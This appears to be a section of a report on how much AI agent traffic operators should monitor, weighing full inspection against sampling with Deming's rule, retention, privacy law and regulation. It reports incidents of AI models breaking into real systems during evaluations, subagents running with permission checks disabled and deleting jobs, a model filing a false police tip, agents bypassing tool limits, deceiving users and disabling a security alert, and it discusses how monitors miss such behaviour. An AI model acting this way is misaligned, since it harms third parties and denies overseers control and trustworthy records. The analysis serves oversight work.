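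Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, an internal group that tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagent logs. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

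Finding the known incidents again is a useful test of the search, like planting test cases. But with only four incidents, a search that finds them all could still have a recall as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The test was also easier than finding an unknown incident, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

A random sample of the 481 million transcripts would probably have included none of the seven runs. A 1% sample, or 4.8 million transcripts, would have had only a 7% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^7). A random sample as large as the set Claude reviewed, 9.2 million transcripts, would have had a 13% chance. Even a run included in the sample might not have been detected, since one of Anthropic's monitors read the record of Mythos 5's attack and misclassified it as a simulation.

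Network records might have exposed the error sooner and with less work. An evaluation without internet access should make no outside connections, so even one is a reason to investigate, and people can spot it without interpreting a transcript.

The stored transcripts also helped Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July, it said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It then restarted the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence about whether their environment was real. Stronger evidence that it was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

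### An agent without a log

Another incident, which ai.rud.is describes from the August Risk Report, left no records to search. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log or monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and the company didn't monitor these subagents either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs on the cluster. Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the damage.

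Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. With the break-ins, by contrast, it could reread the transcripts and change its mind. If the agent had copied data instead of deleting jobs, there might have been no visible damage to alert anyone.

A coverage figure based on logs leaves out a run like this, since the run is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Server token counts would have shown that somebody was using tokens that no log accounted for. But they measure only the amount of text, not what the agent did, so the operator has to compare them with the logs often. An operator that does this every day can lose at most about a day of records before it finds the gap and turns on logging.

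Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it says would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping the permission checks. When it published the Risk Report in mid-August, its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic also concedes in the report that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but the public version leaves out the details. At the end of August, Anthropic announced the wider offline monitoring mentioned earlier and said it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls target mistakes like this one rather than people who deliberately turn off a safeguard.

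### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Further searches found milder misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the cases into four categories. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a token or fee, and worked around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says that they had "minimal real-world impact". They don't contradict the result of the September search, which concerned only other incidents as serious as the four.

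The best-known case involves a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

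The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) gives the dates from the police statement. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

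A monitor that checked the run against its instructions might have found nothing wrong. The instructions, as Anthropic describes them in a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. To flag the run, a monitor would have had to recognise that an invented statement to the police is harmful even though no instruction forbade it. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change this view.

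The police had a copy of the tip in their records, but they had no reason to look for it and found it only after Anthropic told them about it. An operator can use outside records to confirm an incident, but can't count on outsiders to discover it.

Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the tip. It has also restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. The company is still reviewing transcripts from internal agents, training environments and evaluations with web access, so it may well find more cases.

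### How long to keep records

Searches like these depend on stored data. The table shows how much would have remained to search if Anthropic had kept the relevant records for only thirty days. For the contractor platforms, it assumes that the review began as soon as the gap closed.

| Case | Age of the records when Anthropic searched them | What thirty days of records would have contained |
|---|---|---|
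| Contractor platforms | Up to 11 months | About 12 million of the 133 million exchanges |
| Opus 4.6 break-in | About 7 months | Nothing |
| Police tip | 72 days | Nothing |
| Deleted jobs | No monitoring record existed | Nothing |

These were Anthropic's internal records or those of its contractors. Customers' data is harder to search, because some businesses use AI models on zero-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and replies after answering. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for thirty days and is telling zero-retention customers about this.

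A monitor can in principle check each request from a zero-retention customer as it arrives, and block it if necessary. But the operator can't go back to the request after learning of a new kind of attack or discovering that a classifier was switched off. It also can't compare requests made on different days. In the earlier example, an attacker split a job across 20 conversations, and the monitor needed at least five of them to recognise it. Without stored data, the monitor checks each conversation alone, so it never has the five it needs. With thirty days of records, it has all 20 if the job took less than a month, and about ten at a time if the job was spread evenly over two months, which is still enough.

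Anthropic gives this as its main reason for the change, with cyber attacks and the development of biological weapons in mind. Its second reason is customer safety, because attacks from compromised accounts can target the customer's own systems, data or employees. A customer that insists on zero retention therefore gives up some protection. ai.rud.is calls this a standard computer security argument for keeping records, but expects highly regulated customers to leave over the change.

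At the storage price assumed earlier, keeping the invented service's text for a year would cost about $190 a day, but rereading thirty days of traces with the prompted monitor would cost $600,000. If a cheap scan first selected 2% of the traces, as in Anthropic's search, the monitor's share of the cost would fall to $12,000.

An operator with both kinds of customer needs two coverage figures, one for the traffic it can monitor as it passes and one for the traffic it can search later. If zero-retention customers account for a fifth of the invented service's traffic, the operator can monitor 100% of the traffic as it passes but can search only 80% of it a week later.

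### Traffic that no developer can read

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The prompts and replies then stay on that person's machine. Whoever runs the model can monitor the traffic, but the developer can't see it or even count the tokens.

How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are, because a developer's monitoring can't prevent harm that someone can do with a local model. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers some freely available models, such as GLM 5.3, equally capable, but this is a personal opinion without test results behind it.

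Stolen weights would create the same problem for a closed model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its security to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced government attackers, and no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. The site also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as limits on zero retention, among other things, make it harder to use a model without safeguards by other means. Keeping records longer helps Anthropic search its own traffic, but it could therefore make it slightly more attractive to steal a copy whose traffic Anthropic can't see.

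## Deciding whether complete inspection is worth its cost

Factories face a similar choice with the parts they buy. In *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out that if the share of defective parts is stable, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a quality control newsletter from SPC for Excel, explains this rule with examples.

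### Deming's all-or-none rule

Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. The company has to replace defective parts whenever it finds them, so that expense is the same under any policy. If it inspects a fraction f of the parts at random, the remaining cost per part is

**cost = f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2**

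The first term is the cost of inspection, and the second is the cost of defects in uninspected parts. Inspecting one more part adds k1 and saves p × k2 on average, however many parts the company already inspects. The total cost therefore rises or falls in a straight line as f increases, so the company should inspect every part if p is greater than k1/k2 and none if p is smaller.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking everything saved money if more than one in 2,000 transactions contained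 a mistake. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so it was cheaper to check them all.

Deming assumes that inspection finds every defect and that a final test reveals any defect in the finished product. An AI monitor misses some harm and raises false alarms, and there is no final test, so harm that it misses may never come to light. To adapt the rule, let p be the prevalence of harmful traces, r the recall, a the false-positive rate, c the cost of reading a trace, v the cost of reviewing a flag and B the harm averted by catching one harmful trace. Since nearly all traces are harmless, reading one costs about c + v × a, including review. It averts harm worth p × r × B on average. Full coverage therefore pays if

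**B > (c + v × a) / (p × r)**

For the invented service, c is $0.002, p is one in a million and r is 80%. Without review costs, full coverage pays if catching a harmful trace averts more than $2,500 of harm. If reviewing each false positive costs $2.50, the labour cost assumed earlier, the break-even value rises to $5,625. At $5 per review it is $8,750, and halving the false-positive rate would lower it more than making the monitor free would.

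Random sampling doesn't change this value, because a 1% sample costs 1% as much as full coverage and averts 1% as much harm. If full coverage isn't worth its cost by this rule, neither is a sample, at least as a way of catching harm.

Under this rule, complete inspection can be worth its cost for one group of traffic but not another. In the earlier example, agents able to change data made up 5% of the traffic and produced 8 of the 10 harmful traces. The break-even value is about $550 for those agents and $41,600 for everything else. An operator that expects each catch to prevent $5,000 of harm should read all of those agents' traces and only enough of the rest to check that its estimates are still right.

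An operator that already runs a cascade should compare full coverage with the cascade rather than with no monitoring. Running the prompted monitor on every trace would catch 0.8 more harmful traces a day than the earlier cascade and cost about $19,800 more a day, or nearly $25,000 per additional catch, excluding the cost of review.

### Where the rule breaks down

Papadakis, a specialist in industrial inspection, stresses that Deming's rule requires a process under continuous statistical control, with no batches from periods when something has gone wrong. AI traffic rarely meets this condition, because models, users and tools all change. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A prevalence measured at the start of that period would have been an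 unreliable estimate of the prevalence at the end.

According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), manufacturers accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection but inspect everything from new or doubtful ones until the situation improves. A newly released model resembles a new supplier. The situation may not improve quickly, though, since full inspection remained necessary indefinitely in several of Papadakis's manufacturing examples.

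Even when the rule recommends no inspection, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough to know that the process is still under control. For an AI service, that means a small random sample. But when harm is rare, a sample can't show whether complete inspection is worth its cost. If 30 days of sampling at 1% turn up no harmful traces, the invented service could still have up to 12.5 a day. The break-even value could then be as low as $7,000, or so high that no realistic harm would justify complete inspection.

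Unlike defective parts, attackers can choose where to attack. Suppose the operator reads only the agents' traces, which include 8 harmful ones a day, and catches 6.4 of them. If the attackers find out and move 6 of the 8 to unmonitored products, the operator catches only 1.6. An operator relying on the old prevalence figures would still conclude that those products weren't worth reading.

The straight line in Deming's argument also depends on every catch being worth the same. If all 10 of a day's harmful traces come from one stolen account, the first catch is worth far more than the others because it lets the operator close the account. Suppose closing it is worth $100,000 and full coverage, including review, costs $70,000 a day. The best policy is to read about 30% of the traffic. This costs $21,000 and gives a 94% chance of finding the account, for an expected net gain of about $73,000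 a day, compared with $30,000 at full coverage.

B is the harm that the operator can still prevent when the alarm arrives, which may be much less than the total harm. If an agent deletes data worth $100,000 and an offline alert helps save only 5% of it, B is $5,000, which is below the $8,750 needed to justify full coverage. A blocking monitor could save all the data, raising B to $100,000. If each of its 10,000 daily false alarms cost a user $10 and there were no human review, the break-even value would be $15,000, so blocking would be worth its cost.

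Faster intervention also raises B. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a system introduced in November 2026 that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Each job needs an ID, which Control Room checks whenever the job requests output from a model. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. It covers every request but checks only whether the job may continue, so separate monitors have to judge what the agent is doing.

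### Arguments for reading everything

The case for full coverage is strongest when a single event could have very severe consequences. If the invented service averaged one such event a year, full coverage with review would cost about $25.6 million annually and have an 80% chance of catching it. That would be worth the money if the harm averted exceeded $32 million. A 1% sample breaks even at the same value but has a 99.2% chance of missing the event. Deming's rule minimises average cost, which makes sense for inspecting televisions. But a company that one event could bankrupt, or a society that can't reverse the damage, has reason to pay more than the average loss to avoid the event.

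Vendors of monitoring software extend this argument to all agent failures. *The Hidden Cost of Sampling in Agent Observability*, a marketing article by Wells for the vendor Galileo, describes an agent that handles 340,000 requests a week. Everything looks healthy in a 1% sample of 3,400 requests. By the rule of three, there could still be about 300 faulty requests that week. Such a sample can miss rare failures, as Wells says, but it would still reveal common ones. He also cites a Galileo survey in which 70.3% of teams that tested nearly all of their AI's behaviours reported excellent reliability, compared with 32.4% of teams that tested less. That survey measured how many kinds of behaviour the teams tested, not how much traffic they read, and careful teams may have more reliable systems for other reasons.

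Full coverage also helps find harm spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says stopping coordinated espionage can require investigating patterns across many users and interactions. The company wants to automate such investigations almost entirely by 1 January 2027, starting with possible cyber attacks on some of its products. The investigating system needs access to all relevant requests, but an expensive monitor doesn't have to judge each one beforehand.

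Investigators of a known incident need complete records too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. A 1% sample will usually lack the run they need to establish this. But this is a reason to store all traffic rather than inspect it all, and storage costs far less. Srikumar and Nguyen would leave some reasoning steps and tool calls out of the records to save money. This is risky, because Anthropic's offline monitor caught one of its three main break-ins only through the model's reasoning.

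An operator's own records may also be incomplete, since one agent run can pass through several companies' systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends that businesses keep logs of the systems on which agents act and store them where the agents can't reach them. Businesses can then check an agent's account of its actions against those logs instead of trusting it. The advice may serve Mitiga's interests, but a log that the agent can't write to is clearly better evidence.

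Deterrence is the least certain benefit of complete inspection. At a 1% sampling rate, the first detection comes on average at the 125th harmful trace, while at full coverage it comes after one or two. Earlier detection should discourage an employee who could lose a job, but not an attacker who would lose only an account that took five minutes to open. There is also little reason to assume that models behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found surprising. This result concerns awareness of tests, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring.

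### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. 25 cases involved both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied".

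This is good evidence that coverage matters. If each incident had been a single trace in ordinary traffic, a 0.2% sample would have had only an 8% chance of including any of the 44. A 25% sample would have included 11 on average, and full coverage would have given a monitor the chance to catch all of them.

The catalogue shows much more clearly that evidence survived in the 44 cases than that a monitor would have judged them correctly. METR infers from the surviving evidence that monitoring could work, but the catalogue doesn't report a test of a particular monitor on these cases. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 break-in, the evidence also survived, yet the company's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions.

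The catalogue also includes only incidents that somebody found. Of the 44, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (21 of those from Anthropic's system cards) and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. An agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in any of these sources. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report. The catalogue therefore can't show what share of all incidents routine monitoring would catch.

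The finding may also be going out of date. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and called for treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a milder case, in which an OpenAI agent told not to send Slack messages took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert.

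### Privacy and customers' terms

People tell AI models about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Complete monitoring means software reads all of this, even though almost none of it is harmful.

In the EU, automated reading of personal data counts as processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if no person sees the text, so the operator needs a legal basis. It can rely on its legitimate interest in security, but must weigh that interest against users' rights and process only the data it needs for the purpose. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the operator must assess the effects beforehand. The ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications. It is most likely to matter when a model is part of a messaging service or reads a user's e-mail, because the monitor may then read messages from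 people who never agreed to use the model.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic communications, but usually allows it if one party consents. An AI company can argue that it is a party to the conversation, or that users consented by accepting its terms. Some states are stricter. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential communication to consent to its recording. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

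None of these laws sets a maximum share of traffic that an operator may monitor. Under the GDPR, much depends on whether the operator could achieve its purpose by reading less. An operator looking for rare and severe harm has a good reason to read all its traffic, because a small sample would almost certainly miss the harm. It doesn't have that reason when measuring a common fault, since 10,000 traces are enough.

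If the invented service inspects all its traffic, reviewers see about 10,000 harmless conversations a day that the monitor flagged by mistake, compared with 100 at a 1% sampling rate. This weakens the usual reply to the privacy objection, which is that people see only what the monitor flags. A more precise monitor exposes fewer harmless conversations and lowers the cost of review. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to include, from the start, rules on what operators record, who can read it and how long they keep it. Such rules limit the damage from curious employees and stolen logs, but they don't satisfy people who object to software reading their conversations at all.

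Contracts with business customers may restrict monitoring or require zero retention, which prevents the operator from searching the text later. An operator can check such traffic as it passes if the contract allows it. Otherwise, the customer can do some of the monitoring. The TechRadar article points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's run, but the customer has the logs of its own identity, cloud and data systems. The customer can learn how the agent normally behaves in those systems and set alerts for anything unusual. These alerts would catch an unexpected mass download, but probably not harmful advice in a chat.

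### Alerts, weak classifiers and other ways to spend the money

Inspecting more traffic produces more flags, and reviewers in computer security are already under strain, with Srikumar and Nguyen citing a burnout rate of 71%. But reviewers can take the highest-scoring traces first, as described earlier, so the extra flags are a decisive objection to complete inspection only when the monitor can't rank traces well.

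A high coverage figure can also create false confidence in a weak classifier. If recall on real harm is 20% instead of 80%, the invented service's break-even value rises from $8,750 to $35,000, while coverage stays at 100%. Outside tests suggest that overconfidence is a real danger. In 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaving agents. Pre-release tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

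However, a weak classifier performs no better on a sample than on all traffic. An operator that finds the classifier's recall is poor should usually improve it before paying to run it on more traffic.

The most serious alternative is to spend the money on limiting what agents can do. Suppose tighter permissions cost the invented service $5,000 a day and prevent 9 of the 10 daily harmful traces, or about $560 per trace prevented. Full coverage with review would then cost $87,500 for each remaining harmful trace it caught. Where such limits are available, they should usually come before full coverage.

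Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. Limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as they did in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, though network records might have exposed that error without a monitor reading any traces. The monitoring budget may therefore be best spent first on checking that the limits work, and then on reading the traffic of agents that need broad permissions.

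### The oversight process that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic also stopped routinely running one inspection because it found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. The inspection checked a representative sample of Anthropic's post-training data and rewards, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, against the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. According to the roadmap's update of 19 October 2026, a recent repeat on a sample of training data again flagged nothing.

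The decision fits Deming's rule, because a check's value depends on the harm it catches that other checks miss. If existing reviews find everything, another check has no value, however accurate it is. Training data also fits Deming's assumptions better than live traffic does, because the company produces or selects the data and can examine it before use, and attackers usually have less influence over it.

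Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample, which limits what the result can rule out. The check may also have missed the same faults as the existing reviews. Because the process used a sample, the result is weak evidence about whether full inspection would have found more. It shows that additional monitoring can be redundant and that an operator should be willing to stop it. Repeating the check occasionally, as Anthropic did, takes few resources and helps an operator find out whether the additional monitoring is still redundant.

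### What regulators and institutes ask for

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, come closer to requiring complete records than complete inspection. Once the rules apply, these systems must record events automatically and allow people to oversee them effectively. Their providers must collect and analyse data on how they perform in use, in proportion to the risk, and companies that use them must monitor their operation. The Act doesn't specify what share of the traffic an automated monitor has to read, and it doesn't class most ordinary chatbots as high-risk.

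In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues compare three sets of rules for the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of using their models internally. Internal use can last a long time. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer's plan could include inspecting all traffic, but the rules don't set a percentage.

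American guidance is at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes best practices and validated methods as nascent. Its open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published recommended practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to the TechRadar article, these call for monitoring the model, the software that runs it as an agent, the host computer and the network. The article criticises the agencies for leaving out the accounts and access keys through which agents act. An operator could inspect all of an agent's traffic without monitoring those accounts and keys.

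UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. This would be a weak basis for a fixed coverage requirement, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

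A proposal from outside government comes closest to demanding full coverage. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test six claims about their monitoring. One claim is that monitors run in all the settings where a company uses its models internally. This would rule out an unmonitored contractor platform, but a company could satisfy the wording by reading 0.2% of the traffic in each setting. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent running outside the company's control, which would be very hard to defend at a 0.2% sampling rate.

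### Coverage by situation

Complete inspection is easiest to justify for high-risk evaluations, which involve dangerous abilities, often with safeguards removed, and produce far less traffic than a public product. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs, which contained three break-ins. Even if each run had been a hundred times as long as the invented service's average trace, having the prompted monitor read them all once would have cost about $28,000.

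Sampling is easiest to justify for tracking quality. Even Wells, who argues for full coverage of agents' behaviour, accepts sampling for trends in speed and volume, and sampling works equally well for any common fault. Most other traffic falls between these two cases.

| Situation | What speaks for a sample | What speaks for reading everything | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Conversations are private, and most are harmless | A few kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, are too severe to leave to chance | A cheap classifier on all traffic for the severe harms, an expensive monitor on what it selects, and a small random sample of the rest |
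| Tool-using agents | Many runs only read data or take steps that are easy to undo | One action can cause lasting damage, and harm is probably more common than in chat | Every run that can change data, move money or reach sensitive systems, with blocking for the most dangerous actions and a sample of the other runs |
| High-risk evaluations | Very little, apart from the cost of rereading long runs | Traffic is limited, users' privacy is rarely at stake, and isolation can fail | Every run, while it is in progress, together with network records |
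| Quality tracking | Precision depends on the size of the sample, not on its share of the traffic | Only faults too rare for a sample to find | A random sample of about 10,000 traces, larger for comparing two versions of a model |
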